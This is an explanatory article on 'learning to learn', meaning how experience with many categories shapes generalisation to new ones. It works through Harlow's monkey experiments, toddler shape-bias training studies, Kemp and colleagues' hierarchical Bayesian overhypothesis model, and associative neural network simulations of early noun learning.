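# Learning to learn in neural networks: how experience with many categories shapes generalisation to new ones

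## Generalising from one example of a new category

Learning to learn is any improvement in how well a learner handles new learning problems that comes from experience with earlier ones. Thomas (2019), in *Learning to learn*, traces the idea to the 1890s, when it went by names such as "transfer of training". The phrase appears in a 1942 commentary by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who remarked that people and animals become better experimental subjects as they go through more experiments. Researchers have since looked for the effect in monkeys, toddlers and artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Much of this work concerns categories, which are sets of things that share a name or label. The hard case is a new category of which the learner has seen only one member.

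If an adult holds up a blue wooden arch and calls it a "dax", the word could mean all arches, all blue things, all wooden things, the top half of an arch, or blue arches on tables. More examples would rule out some possible meanings but never leave only one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the same point in 1960 with a traveller who sees a stranger point into the distance and say "Gavagai!"

To generalise from an example, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples. "Bias" is not a criticism here. Feinman and Lake (2018) explain in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* that prior knowledge has to settle whatever the data leave open. Some of that knowledge must be there from the start for learning to begin, but experiments are needed to find out how much of the rest can come from experience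 with other categories.

### Goodman's marbles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described in 1955 how experience could supply such knowledge, and Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) retell his example in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one marble from a new bag, and it is black. Most people would now bet that all the marbles in that bag are black.

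Drawing one black marble from a bag cannot by itself justify betting that the rest are black. Suppose each bag in a stack holds ten marbles, each black or white. Before the draw, the bag could contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles. Drawing a black one rules out only the all-white bag, so ten possibilities remain. If we also believe that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour, only the all-black bag remains. Goodman called this kind of belief an overhypothesis, meaning a belief about categories in general that limits the hypotheses considered for any one category.

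The overhypothesis is not specific to black or white, so it applies equally to a bag whose first marble is green, a colour not yet seen in the stack. It is learned from the earlier bags, and if each of those had held a mixture, the same black marble would be weak evidence about the other marbles in its bag.

With categories in place of bags, the example separates two abilities. First-order generalisation is extending a learned name to new members of a category met in training, like predicting the next marble from a bag already half empty. Second-order generalisation is extending a new name, from one or a few examples, to other members of a category never met in training, like predicting the next marble from a new bag. A learner can manage the first without the second if it learns about each old bag but not what bags have in common. Kemp and colleagues formalised the inference in a hierarchical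 Bayesian model, which infers facts about single categories and about categories in general at the same time.

### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949, the American psychologist Harry Harlow gave the classic demonstration that animals improve at learning itself. He showed a rhesus monkey two objects, one of which hid food. The same pair appeared for several trials, sometimes with the objects' positions swapped, and then a new pair replaced it. Each pair was a separate problem, and the monkeys worked through 344 of them.

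A monkey can only guess on the first trial of a problem, but a perfect learner would always get the second trial right, whether or not the first guess was correct. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports Harlow's finding that monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first 8 problems, barely above chance, and on over 90% in the last 112.

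Knowledge about the objects cannot explain this, because a property that went with food in one problem might go with no food in the next. Getting used to the apparatus cannot explain it either, since the monkeys normally had plenty of practice at moving objects for food before such training began. They seem instead to have learned a procedure, which Harlow's student Marvin Levine later named "win-stay, lose-shift", of repeating the first choice if it brought food and otherwise taking the other object. Harlow called what they had learned "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem". *Going back to “basics”* (Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) describes his follow-up, in which the rewarded and unrewarded objects swapped roles partway through. The same monkeys did better on this seemingly harder task than they had on the original.

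Harlow doubted that his monkeys remembered much about the individual pairs, but he probably underestimated their memory. Medin cites a 1959 experiment in which four monkeys trained on 72 pairs still chose correctly about 90% of the time 30 to 210 days later. An animal can evidently learn a general procedure and also remember particular facts.

The evidence on variety is more mixed. In one study that Medin reviews, 2,000 trials on six pairs gave monkeys no advantage on new problems. In another, monkeys who met seven repeated problems and three new ones each day later did worse on new objects than monkeys whose ten daily problems were all new. Yet five monkeys did excellently with new objects after learning ten preliminary problems and then training on only four objects in every possible pairing. In that training, an object that was right in one problem was wrong in another, so memorising objects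 was useless and the monkeys had to watch what happened on each first trial. This may explain their success, but memorising was equally useless for one group in the study with repeated problems, and that group also lagged.

Medin thought the effect "need not be considered a complex abstractive process". On his account, an object that has just yielded food arouses an expectation of food. That expectation feels the same in every problem, whatever the objects look like, and the monkey learns to follow it. If he is right, a monkey can behave as though it had a rule without any complex abstraction.

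### Four invented names

In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar object with an invented name and asked which other objects had the same name. Some choices matched the object in shape and others in properties such as texture or size, and the children favoured shape. This tendency to extend a new object name by shape rather than by colour or texture is called the shape bias. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, report that it grows stronger between 18 and 24 months and is more closely related to the number of nouns a child knows than to age. They also point out that the standard test demands little of vision. The shapes are simple and the right answer is an exact copy, so a child mainly needs to know that shape is the property that counts.

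A correlation between the shape bias and vocabulary does not show which causes the other. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tried to settle this by teaching children the bias early. They hypothesised that a child first learns what particular names refer to, then learns that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped, and then notices that things with the same name generally share a shape, which makes each new name easier to learn.

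Sixteen children aged 17 months, too young to extend names consistently by shape, took part in the study, and half of them received training. Once a week, each trained child played with four pairs of objects called "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". The two objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in everything else, including whether they were made of fur or metal. The experimenter named each object at least ten times in a five-minute game. Halfway through, the experimenter showed the child an object of a different shape that matched one of the pair in colour and the other in texture, said that it was not a wif (or a zup), and put it away.

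Accounts of the study differ on its length because it had two experiments, and the length of each can be counted with or without the test weeks. The first experiment had seven weekly training sessions, with tests in weeks 8 and 9. The second had six sessions, with tests in weeks 7 and 8.

The first-order test used the trained names. The experimenter held up a familiar zup and asked the child to find another among three new objects, one matching it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. The second-order test, a week later, had the same form, but every object and every name was new.

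The second experiment, with 24 other children, repeated the training and added two comparison groups. One played with the same objects but never heard them named. The other heard category names for four pairs of objects, two pairs sharing a colour and two sharing a texture. Unless marked otherwise, the table gives the share of trials on which children picked the shape match, which would be 33% if they guessed.

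| Group (eight children each) | First-order test | Second-order test |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: names, same-shape pairs | 88% | 70% |
| Experiment 1: no training | 36% | 34% |
| Experiment 2: names, same-shape pairs | 66% | 65% |
| Experiment 2: same-shape pairs, no names | 62% | 32% |
| Experiment 2: names, mixed pairs | 67% (by the property each pair shared) | 34% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Children who heard no names while playing with the objects still learned their shapes well enough to pass the first-order test, where they extended a name they had just heard for the first time. They were at chance on the second-order test. Children with the mixed pairs also learned their categories but did not generalise to new ones, since the four categories had no organising property in common. Second-order generalisation appeared only when children had both the names and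 a regularity that held across all the categories.

The exact rates are not very reliable, because the groups were small and the main condition's first-order score fell from 88% to 66% between experiments that differed by one training session. The contrast between 65% and about 33% on the second-order test is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

Surprisingly, the training was also followed by faster growth in the children's vocabulary of object names. Parents recorded the words their children said on a standard checklist. Between weeks 1 and 8 of the first experiment, the trained children gained 41.4 object names on average and the untrained children 13.8, while gains in other words did not differ. Parents in the trained group might have started coaching at home, which is partly why the second experiment brought every family to the laboratory on the same schedule. Children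 taught with names and same-shape pairs were still ahead of the mixed group in object names by the fifth session and ahead of the no-names group by the seventh. The bias probably helped because most of the nouns that toddlers learn first name things of similar shape.

The children already knew other object names before they were trained on the four categories, though. The percentage gains in the first experiment (256% and 78%) imply that both groups began with about sixteen to eighteen, so the training may have completed a generalisation that had already begun. Smith and colleagues also concede that their pairs were unusual in having only shape in common, and that this may have sped up learning.

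One answer to Quine's question of how a learner works out what a new word means is that children may need no built-in constraint on meanings, because learning names trains their attention. Others would say that the children come to assume that names go with shapes. *Knowledge as Process* (Smith, Colunga and Yoshida, 2010) discusses a related bias, the expectation that each object has only one name, and argues that assumptions and attention belong to different levels of explanation, just as hunger and hormone levels can both explain why someone ate a cookie. If that is right, a shape bias describes what a learner does without specifying the mechanism, which can be inspected in a neural network.

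### How a network could come to have a bias

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number attached, its weight. Feinman and Lake built a small one for a version of the toddlers' task. An object enters as a list of 60 zeros and ones, 20 each for its shape, colour and texture. These values feed 30 hidden units, so called because they sit between input and output. If the inputs are $x_i$ and the weights on unit $j$'s connections are $w_{ij}$, the unit produces

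$$h_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ij}x_i + b_j\Big),$$

where $b_j$ is an adjustable constant. The 30 resulting values are the object's hidden activations, in effect the network's own description of it. A last layer turns them into a probability for each possible name.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are guesses. Training shows the network an object, compares its output with the right name and computes a loss, which is zero if the network gave that name a probability of 1 and rises as the probability falls. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss $L$, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

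$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Thousands of such steps make up the training. Afterwards an experimenter can give the network a version of the toddlers' test by asking which of three new objects produces hidden activations most like those of the example.

Such training could give a network a bias about new categories in two different ways. The first is through features fixed in its weights. If shape always predicts the name and colour never does, training can strengthen the connections that carry shape and weaken the others. Two arches then produce similar hidden activations whatever their colours, and the network treats a new arch as another dax without further learning. This resembles the attention to shape that Smith and colleagues describe, although in their account it depends on hearing a name.

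The other way is for the network to run a procedure on the examples it is shown. The labelled examples are part of the input, alongside the new item, and the weights encode a method for using them. "Win-stay, lose-shift" is one such method. A network that followed it would take its last choice and the outcome as input, and would get its second choice right without any change to its weights. Using examples in the current input to answer a query, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

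Explaining Harlow's results requires a learner that uses the outcome of the first trial, because a fixed preference for one kind of object could not produce 90% success when the rewarded object is chosen arbitrarily. The toddlers' results do not require such a learner, because a child who simply finds shape more noticeable when someone is naming things would pass both tests.

*Structure learning in action* (Braun, Mehring and Wolpert, 2010) illustrates an intermediate case with a machine that has a hundred dials. Setting it for a new job means searching through all the combinations. But someone who has set it for many related jobs may notice that the good settings all fall along one line, and can build a single master dial that moves the hundred together. Finding the line is slow, but each new job is then quick because only the master dial has to be turned. In a network the dials are the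 weights, and the first layer of Feinman and Lake's small example has 1,800 of them. A network could therefore learn a new category by changing its weights in very few steps, if earlier training had left them where a small change was enough.

Researchers can test whether a network has a fixed preference for shape or has learned to infer which feature matters by showing it two examples of a new category that share a colour but differ in shape. A network with the preference built into its weights will keep choosing by shape, while one that infers the relevant feature from the examples can switch to colour, provided its training included both categories defined by shape and categories defined by colour.

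## Learning at two levels in a hierarchical Bayesian model

Suppose someone has emptied several bags of marbles and then draws one marble from a new bag. To predict what else the new bag contains, they have to weigh that marble against what the earlier bags showed. The hierarchical Bayesian model that Kemp and colleagues published in 2007 does this in a few lines of probability theory. Every quantity in the model has a stated meaning, so we can work out on paper how old categories change a prediction about a new one.

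### From counts to an overhypothesis

The data are counts. If someone draws five marbles from bag 7 and four are black, the counts for that bag are $y_7 = [4, 1]$. The bag also has a true mix of colours, which the learner cannot see. If 60% of its marbles are black, the mix is $\theta_7 = [0.6, 0.4]$. The model connects the two:

$$y_i \mid n_i \sim \text{Multinomial}(\theta_i)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "is a random draw from", and $n_i$ is the number of marbles taken from bag $i$. Each marble comes out black with a probability equal to the share of black marbles in its bag, regardless of the other draws.

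The mixes have a source of their own:

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha\beta)$$

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over mixes, so one draw from it is a complete list of proportions such as $[0.6, 0.4]$. For example, a factory could draw a mix of colours for each bag before filling it. Two settings control the draws. $\beta$ is the overall mix of colours across all the bags, and $\alpha$ is a single positive number that controls how mixed the individual bags are.

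If $\alpha$ is small, nearly every bag holds almost only one colour, and $\beta$ determines what share of the bags are mostly black. If $\alpha$ is large, every bag has roughly the mix $\beta$. A stack with equal numbers of all-black and all-white bags has the same $\beta$ as a stack in which every bag is half black and half white, but a smaller $\alpha$.

The learner does not know the factory's settings, so the model needs prior probabilities for them:

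$$\beta \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1), \qquad \alpha \sim \text{Exponential}(\lambda)$$

The prior on $\beta$ makes every overall mix equally probable at the start. The prior on $\alpha$ makes small values more probable than large ones, so the model initially favours uniform bags slightly. Kemp and colleagues set the mean of the prior on $\alpha$, $\lambda$, to 1 throughout and report that other values hardly change the qualitative predictions.

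The model then learns by applying Bayes' rule. For each combination of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and bag mixes, it multiplies the prior probability by the probability that this combination would produce the observed counts, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives probabilities for the mix in each bag together with the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that describe bags in general. Each pair of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values is an overhypothesis, because it limits what any one bag is likely to contain.

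If marbles vary in material as well as colour, the model has a separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each dimension. If we replace bags with categories and marbles with objects, the model has a shape bias when $\alpha$ is low for shape and higher for colour and texture.

### What one black marble is worth

Suppose that black and white are equally common overall and that the first marble from a new bag is black. The probability that the next one is black too is

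$$P = \frac{0.5\,\alpha + 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

In effect, $\alpha$ is the number of imaginary marbles that the learner has already drawn from the bag in the overall proportions. The real black marble adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of the probability that the next marble is black. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this probability is $1.05/1.1$, or about 0.95. At $\alpha = 10$ it is $6/11$, or about 0.55, barely above the 0.5 before the draw. *Hierarchical models*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model as a short program, puts the dividing line at $\alpha = 1$, below which a single observation counts for more than the general pattern.

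The calculation also works for a colour that no earlier bag contained. Suppose there are ten possible colours, all equally common overall. If the first marble from a new bag is green, the next one is green with probability $(0.1\alpha + 1)/(\alpha + 1)$, which is 0.92 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The model can do this only if the modeller has allowed for colours that have not yet appeared in the stack.

A model that starts with fixed values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ learns nothing about a new bag from the old ones. If the learner already knows the factory's settings, each bag's mix is a separate draw, like each roll of a die that everyone knows to be fair:

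$$p(\theta_{\text{new}} \mid y_1, \dots, y_{20}, y_{\text{new}}) = p(\theta_{\text{new}} \mid y_{\text{new}})$$

Kemp and colleagues ran such a version for comparison. *The acquisition of inductive constraints* (Kemp, 2008) gives its settings as $\alpha = 1$ and equal shares of the two colours. After ten all-white bags, ten all-black bags and one black marble from a new bag, this version estimated that 75% of the new bag was black, which is the formula's value for $\alpha = 1$. It gave the same estimate when the twenty earlier bags were mixed. The full model's estimate after the uniform bags was 99%, which would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.02 in the formula.

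When $\alpha$ is unknown, the old bags provide evidence about it. The formula for $P$ also gives the probability that the second marble from any bag matches the first, which is 0.95 if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 0.75 if $\alpha$ is 1. One matching pair therefore favours the lower value by a factor of only 1.27, but the factors multiply, so 32 matching pairs from 32 bags favour it by about 2,200 to one.

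*Learning Overhypotheses* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2006), the conference paper that first presented the model, describes learning an overhypothesis as learning a prior distribution. This partly answers the common complaint that a modeller can make a Bayesian model of the mind fit almost any behaviour by choosing the right prior, because a hierarchical model learns the prior for a new bag from the old bags. The complaint still applies to the priors on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but those are simple. Without $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a modeller would have to write down one very complicated prior over all the bags together to get the same predictions.

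### How well it fits people's guesses

In 1983 the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues asked people to imagine landing on a little-known island and meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of the Barratos tribe. People guessed that nearly all Barratos were brown but that far fewer were obese. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 20 invented tribes of 20 people each, in which skin colour was the same throughout each tribe and obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. Given one brown-skinned, obese Barratos man, the model predicted that almost the whole tribe was brown, but it needed many more examples to predict that most were obese.

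The modellers built into the invented tribes the same pattern that people had given as their reason, so the match is less impressive than it looks. It shows that the guesses make sense for someone with that kind of experience, but it cannot show that people reached them this way.

The data from the toddlers whom Smith and colleagues trained on "wifs" and "zups" are a better test, since the training objects are on record. The model received the eight training objects as lists of features, grouped into four same-shape pairs. It then computed the probability that each of three new objects belonged to the same category as a given example. The object that matched the example in shape was the most probable for both trained and new categories, by a slightly larger margin for the trained ones. The children's scores have the same order in both experiments, although nobody tried to match the exact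 percentages.

A calculation shows why eight objects can be enough. If there are ten possible shapes, equally common overall, a pair with the same shape has probability 0.92 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.55 at $\alpha = 1$, so four such pairs favour the lower value by about 8 to one. For texture, a mismatched pair has probability 0.08 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.45 at $\alpha = 1$, so four of them favour the higher value by about 900 to one. Mismatches are strong evidence because they are rare when $\alpha$ is low. Most of what the model learns from these objects is that texture and colour do not matter for category membership. This fits Smith and colleagues' suspicion that pairs with nothing but shape in common had sped up the learning.

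The model treats all dimensions alike, so it should learn a bias towards another dimension as easily as one towards shape. In *Acquiring Word Learning Biases*, Sim, Yuan and Xu (2011) tested this with 48 three-year-olds. In a session of about ten minutes, some children heard names for objects that shared a surface pattern and others heard names for objects that shared a shape. A control group had no training. The children then extended names to new objects, choosing between a pattern match and a shape match. Children trained on patterns chose the pattern match 59% of the time, compared with 27% in the control group and 16% in the group trained on shape.

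That is a large shift for ten minutes, though it left the children only slightly past an even split. Biases towards other dimensions may be harder to teach. In a 2002 study, the psychologist Larissa Samuelson tried to teach one group of toddlers a shape bias and another a material bias, and only the shape group learned theirs. Sim and colleagues think material may be harder to notice. The model doesn't represent how noticeable a dimension is.

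### Many categories, few examples of each

Kemp and colleagues examined how best to use 64 marbles to teach the model that bags are uniform in colour. They divided the marbles evenly among different numbers of bags, half containing only black marbles and half only white, and computed the average $\alpha$ that the model inferred. Two marbles from each of 32 bags gave the lowest $\alpha$, meaning that the model was most confident of uniformity. One marble from each of 64 bags gave no information about uniformity and left $\alpha$ at its prior mean of 1.

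The first marble from a bag is no evidence about $\alpha$, since it is black with probability 0.5 whatever $\alpha$ is. The second is the most informative, and each one after that adds less, because an eleventh black marble after ten black ones is likely even if $\alpha$ is 1. So 32 marbles from each of two bags favour an $\alpha$ of 0.1 over 1 by only about 17 to one, compared with about 2,200 to one for two marbles from each of 32 bags.

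Near the optimum, though, the exact split matters little. By the same formula, drawing four marbles from each of 16 bags is almost as informative as drawing two from each of 32. The practical advice is to use many categories and a few examples, at least two, of each.

Kemp and colleagues offered this as a prediction for experiments on children. Sim and colleagues happened to make a related comparison. Half of their trained children saw two categories of eight objects, and the other half saw four categories of four. The arrangement made no difference to the children's choices. But only 32 children received training, none saw pairs, and the model predicts only a modest gap between the two arrangements.

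### General knowledge before particular knowledge

According to Smith and colleagues, children learn which shapes go with particular names before they notice the general pattern. In the model, both kinds of knowledge develop together, and the data determine which is more certain. After 32 marbles are drawn from each of two bags that each hold a single colour, the model is certain about those bags but uncertain about bags in general. If two marbles are instead drawn from each of 32 bags, and 22 pairs are mixed, five are white and five are black, the model becomes fairly certain that bags in general are mixed but remains uncertain about the contents of any one bag.

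*Hierarchical models* gives a simpler example, in which every bag holds red and blue marbles in the proportion two to one and the learner draws a single marble from each. The estimate of the overall mix improves faster than the estimate for any one bag. The estimate for the first bag also keeps improving, even though no more marbles are drawn from it, because the learner is finding out about bags in general. The chapter calls this the "blessing of abstraction". It depends on drawing from many bags. When all the marbles come from one bag, the learner learns about that bag quickly and about bags in general slowly. In this example $\alpha$ is fixed and the learner estimates only the overall mix. Single draws are enough for that, but not for learning whether bags are uniform.

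Psychologists often assume that abstract knowledge is innate if it appears early in childhood. Kemp and colleagues point out that children might instead learn some of it, faster than they learn the particulars. They suggest that a child could learn that objects hold together and keep their shape before knowing much about any single object. In his thesis, Kemp concedes that the order proposed by Smith and colleagues may be right for the shape bias. He looks for children learning abstract knowledge first in areas where they have many sparse or noisy observations, such as grammar.

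Experiments so far have found that people learn the two kinds of knowledge equally well. The three-year-olds in the study by Sim and colleagues did equally well on first-order and second-order tests. Perfors and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Learning to learn categories*, obtained the same result with 18 adults. They also extended the model so that it infers which objects belong together. Their objects had eight features, four of which tended to be the same within a category. On half the trials the objects were already sorted, and on the other half participants sorted them first. Participants then answered one first-order and one second-order question.

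The second-order question was not reliably harder than the first-order question for either the model or the adults. However, the sorted objects stayed on the screen throughout, so the first-order question did not test memory, in which knowledge of particular categories might have been weaker. People's performance also dropped much more than the model's when they had to sort the objects themselves. They generalised well on the two thirds of those trials in which their groups largely matched the true ones.

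### Objects and substances

Shape is a good guide to whether an object is a cup, but not to whether a puddle is milk. By the age of three, children seem to know that solid objects with the same name share a shape and that substances with the same name share a material or colour. A model with a single $\alpha$ for shape cannot represent this difference.

Kemp and colleagues therefore let the model sort categories into kinds, each with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

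$$\theta_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha_{z_i}\beta_{z_i})$$

Here $z_i$ is the kind to which category $i$ belongs. The model has to infer which categories go together and how many kinds there are. Its prior over groupings is the Chinese restaurant process, which assigns categories to kinds one at a time. A category joins an existing kind with probability proportional to the number of categories already in it, and starts a new kind with probability proportional to a constant, set to 0.5. The second category joins the first one's kind with probability $1/1.5$, or two thirds. The process allows any grouping but favours those with few kinds.

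The training set had four categories with two examples each. The examples within each of the two solid categories had the same shape but different materials, while those within each of the two non-solid categories had the same material but different shapes. The test added one example from a new solid category and one from a new non-solid category. Six categories can be grouped into kinds in 203 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. The model put the solid categories in one kind and the non-solid ones in another. It extended the new solid category by shape and the new non-solid one by material, but the preferences were slight, with all the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

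In this result, $\beta$ represents the tendency of members of one kind to be solid, so the model can assign a new solid thing to that kind after a single example. $\alpha$ then determines how the model extends the thing's name. The model also reproduces the results of a 2002 experiment in which Susan Jones and Linda Smith taught children two biases at once, to extend names by shape and texture for things with eyes and by shape alone for things without.

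### What the model takes for granted

The model receives each object as a list of values, one for shape, one for texture and so on, so it does not have to learn that shape is a dimension. The modellers also assume that it can recognise an unfamiliar shape as a new value on the shape dimension, and the model treats the dimensions as independent. A child has to derive something like that list from light on the retina, which may be much of the difficulty.

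The modellers also choose the prior at the top and the form of each line. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that overhypotheses do not come "out of thin air", and aim for starting assumptions simple enough that nobody would object to them. Some critics would say that such a model discovers nothing, since every value of $\alpha$ was among its hypotheses from the start. Kemp replies in his thesis that any learner's hypotheses are fixed from the start in this way. Even a neural network that grows by adding units can only ever reach a fixed set of states.

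The model's failure to explain the effect of names is more specific. In the model, a name only marks which objects belong together, so any other sign of membership would work as well. Yet the toddlers who played with the same pairs without hearing names performed at chance on new categories. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have realised that each pair was a category, and that an experimenter could test this by telling children that two objects are the same kind of thing without naming them.

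*How specific is the shape bias?* reports something similar in three-year-olds, who went by shape both when extending a new name and when asked for an object of the same kind. This counts against a bias tied to naming alone. But three-year-olds have already learned hundreds of names, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how a 17-month-old acquires the bias.

The other possible repair gives names a special role. Ivanova and Hofer (2020), in *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, built a Bayesian model in which hearing a name brings in a separate overhypothesis that favours shape. In adults, names speed up the learning of categories that differ in shape, even when feedback already shows which items belong together, and slow down the learning of categories that differ in texture or brightness. The model reproduces both effects. However, Ivanova and Hofer set the link between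 names and shape by hand, which leaves open how a child comes to connect the two. The advantage from names also disappeared when they changed one parameter that governs how strictly the prior restricts the learner.

### In what sense the model is structured

Models of this type are often called symbolic or structured, in contrast to neural networks. They belong to the rational approach to word learning, which Spencer, Perone and colleagues describe as one of "hypotheses, evidence, and structured inference". The marble model fits that description because it separates knowledge about one category from knowledge about categories in general, and each number in it has a meaning that can be stated in a sentence. For example, one can tell whether the model has a shape bias from the $\alpha$ for shape alone.

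This is one of the least structured hierarchical Bayesian models. It contains only single numbers and lists of proportions, with no rules, grammar or logic. The version with kinds has a little more structure because it divides categories into discrete groups. Other hierarchical Bayesian models generate family trees of concepts, networks of causes or parse trees of sentences. Kemp's thesis treats this capacity for rich representations as the difference between the approach and neural networks with many layers, which can also have several levels and learn by probabilistic inference.

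The model also does not describe the mechanism by which people learn. Kemp and colleagues computed its predictions by numerical integration and by random sampling, in some cases with 30 runs of 50,000 steps, and did not suggest that children do anything similar. Their claim concerns which conclusions the evidence supports, and researchers still use the model to assess this. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, applied it to artificial sentences about 32 invented categories of objects. The model inferred an $\alpha$ of 0.005 when every category had a constant shape and 0.78 when the constant feature varied at random from one category to the next. The sentences therefore contained evidence for the regularity, so if a network trained on them failed to learn it, the cause was not a lack of evidence.

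## Associative networks trained on a child's vocabulary

The hierarchical Bayesian model leaves open how a child acquires a shape bias. Linda Smith and her colleagues have proposed a mechanism, usually called the attentional learning account, which is the idea behind their training study with toddlers. On this account, a child who learns many particular names learns that shape determines what else has the same name. The child then comes to attend to shape when someone names a solid thing, even an unfamiliar one. Substances such as juice keep their material but not their shape, so their names would train attention to material in the same way.

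The account works only if the nouns toddlers know contain this regularity, and if a learner that merely links names with particular things can pick it up.

### The regularity in early nouns

Samuelson and Smith (1999), in *Early noun vocabularies*, looked for the regularity in 312 nouns from a standard checklist on which parents mark the words their toddlers say. Thirteen students judged whether the things each noun names are solid, and whether they are alike in shape, colour or material. Another thirteen judged whether each noun was a count noun, which takes a plural ("cups"), or a mass noun, which normally does not ("juice"). The study used a judgement only if at least eleven of the thirteen students agreed.

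By this standard, 197 nouns named solid things, 14 named non-solid things, and the rest, such as "egg" and "towel", were unclear. Of the nouns for solid things, 61% named categories whose members share a shape. Half of the nouns for non-solid things named categories whose members share a material. A child who knew the whole list would therefore have about 120 nouns from which to learn that solid things are named by shape, but only about seven from which to learn that non-solid things are named by material.

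Parents' speech has this imbalance too, so it may not come from children picking out the names of solid things from everything they hear. Samuelson and Smith cite a study in which 74% of the nouns that mothers used most often while playing with young children named solid things, and 58% named categories whose members share a shape.

Samuelson and Smith also tested 58 children aged 17 to 33 months. Each child heard a name for an object, such as a wooden disc with a wedge cut out or a U made of pink hair gel, and chose between something of the same shape and something of the same material. Only children who knew more than about 150 nouns reliably extended names for solid things by shape. Children did not reliably extend names for substances by material at any vocabulary size. Vocabulary predicted the shape choices slightly better than age did, but the two are closely correlated and age alone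 only narrowly missed statistical significance, so the study cannot clearly separate their effects.

Others think that children bring the distinction between objects and substances to word learning, so their vocabulary does not have to teach it. Quine had suggested that children learn it from language, partly through grammar such as "a cup" and "some juice". Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested two-year-olds who had not yet mastered that grammar. They already extended names for solid things by shape and, less strongly, names for substances by material.

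### A network that learns by association

A neural network can help answer whether associations alone could produce the distinction. Colunga and Smith built one with three layers in *From the Lexicon to Expectations About Kinds* (2005). The word layer has one unit for each word. The perceptual layer has 12 units for shape, 12 for material, one for "solid" and one for "non-solid". These two layers connect only through a hidden layer of 30 units. Activity flows in both directions until it stops changing, a process called settling.

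The network learns by a Hebbian rule, meaning that a connection grows stronger when the units at its two ends are active together. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the two units, each learning step changes the weight between them by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \pm\,\eta\, a_i a_j,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The sign is positive in a phase when the program holds the correct pattern in place, and negative in a phase when the network settles freely. Once the network produces the correct pattern by itself, the two changes cancel and the weights stop moving. The rule uses only what is happening at the two ends of one connection. It contains nothing about shape as a dimension, or about what categories have in common.

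To test for a bias, Colunga and Smith gave the trained network a new object, then one with the same shape but a different material, then one with the same material but a different shape. They recorded the hidden activations each time and measured the distance $d$ between those for the first object and those for each alternative. Subtracting $d$ from the largest distance found in the simulations gives a similarity $s$, and the probability of choosing the shape match is

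$$P(\text{shape}) = \frac{s_{\text{shape}}}{s_{\text{shape}} + s_{\text{material}}}.$$

If the largest distance is 10 and the shape and material matches lie at distances of 4 and 6, their similarities are 6 and 4, and the probability of choosing the shape match is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. Preferences measured this way tend to look mild, so their direction and consistency matter more than their size.

### Learning two biases at once

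The first experiment used an idealised vocabulary of 20 words (an appendix gives 24). Half of the words each named solid things that shared a shape but varied randomly in material, and the other half each named non-solid things that shared a material but varied randomly in shape. Ten networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, were each trained on 100 different instances of every word.

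Before training, the networks had no preference. Afterwards they favoured the shape match for new solid things and the material match for new non-solid things. Eight of the ten networks learned both biases, and the other two learned only one. The result also held when Colunga and Smith added random values for size and location, so that the relevant property made up only a quarter of the input.

The networks had to learn more than one general preference, because the relevant dimension depended on whether the thing was solid. When the "solid" unit was on, differences in shape changed the hidden layer's activations more than differences in material did, and when the "non-solid" unit was on, the reverse was true. The networks learned this second-order generalisation only from pairings of words with instances. However, training had sampled from across the space of random patterns that the new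 objects came from, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has suggested may be crucial for networks to generalise so broadly.

Real vocabularies are less regular, so for their second experiment Colunga and Smith based 24 categories on 149 early English nouns, in proportions taken from adults' judgements of those nouns. Solid categories far outnumbered non-solid ones, and some categories were exceptions, just as "bubble" names non-solid things of one shape and "soap" names solid things of one material. Colunga and Smith also gave non-solid things a narrower range of shapes, because a chair, a ladder and a log differ far more in shape than three puddles do. All ten networks acquired both biases.

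Before any training, however, the networks already preferred the material match for non-solid things, though they were at chance for solid ones. This was because the non-solid things had a narrow range of shapes. Two puddles of different shape are still much alike, so if they are also made of the same material, they produce nearly identical activations in any network, trained or not. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that such networks can learn a material bias, since its solid and non-solid shapes came from the same range.

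### Testing the predictions on children

Colunga and Smith treated the model's preference for material before any learning as a prediction about children, even though children usually show the shape bias earlier than the material bias. Toddlers who know few nouns should choose by material when substances lie in natural blobs, because the blobs hardly differ in shape, but not when the substances are moulded into distinctive shapes.

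Twelve children aged 18 to 28 months were tested with mixtures such as shaving cream with coloured sand. They chose the same material more often than chance when the mixture lay in a mound or a smear, but only at chance level when it formed a squared-off U or a circle with a slice missing.

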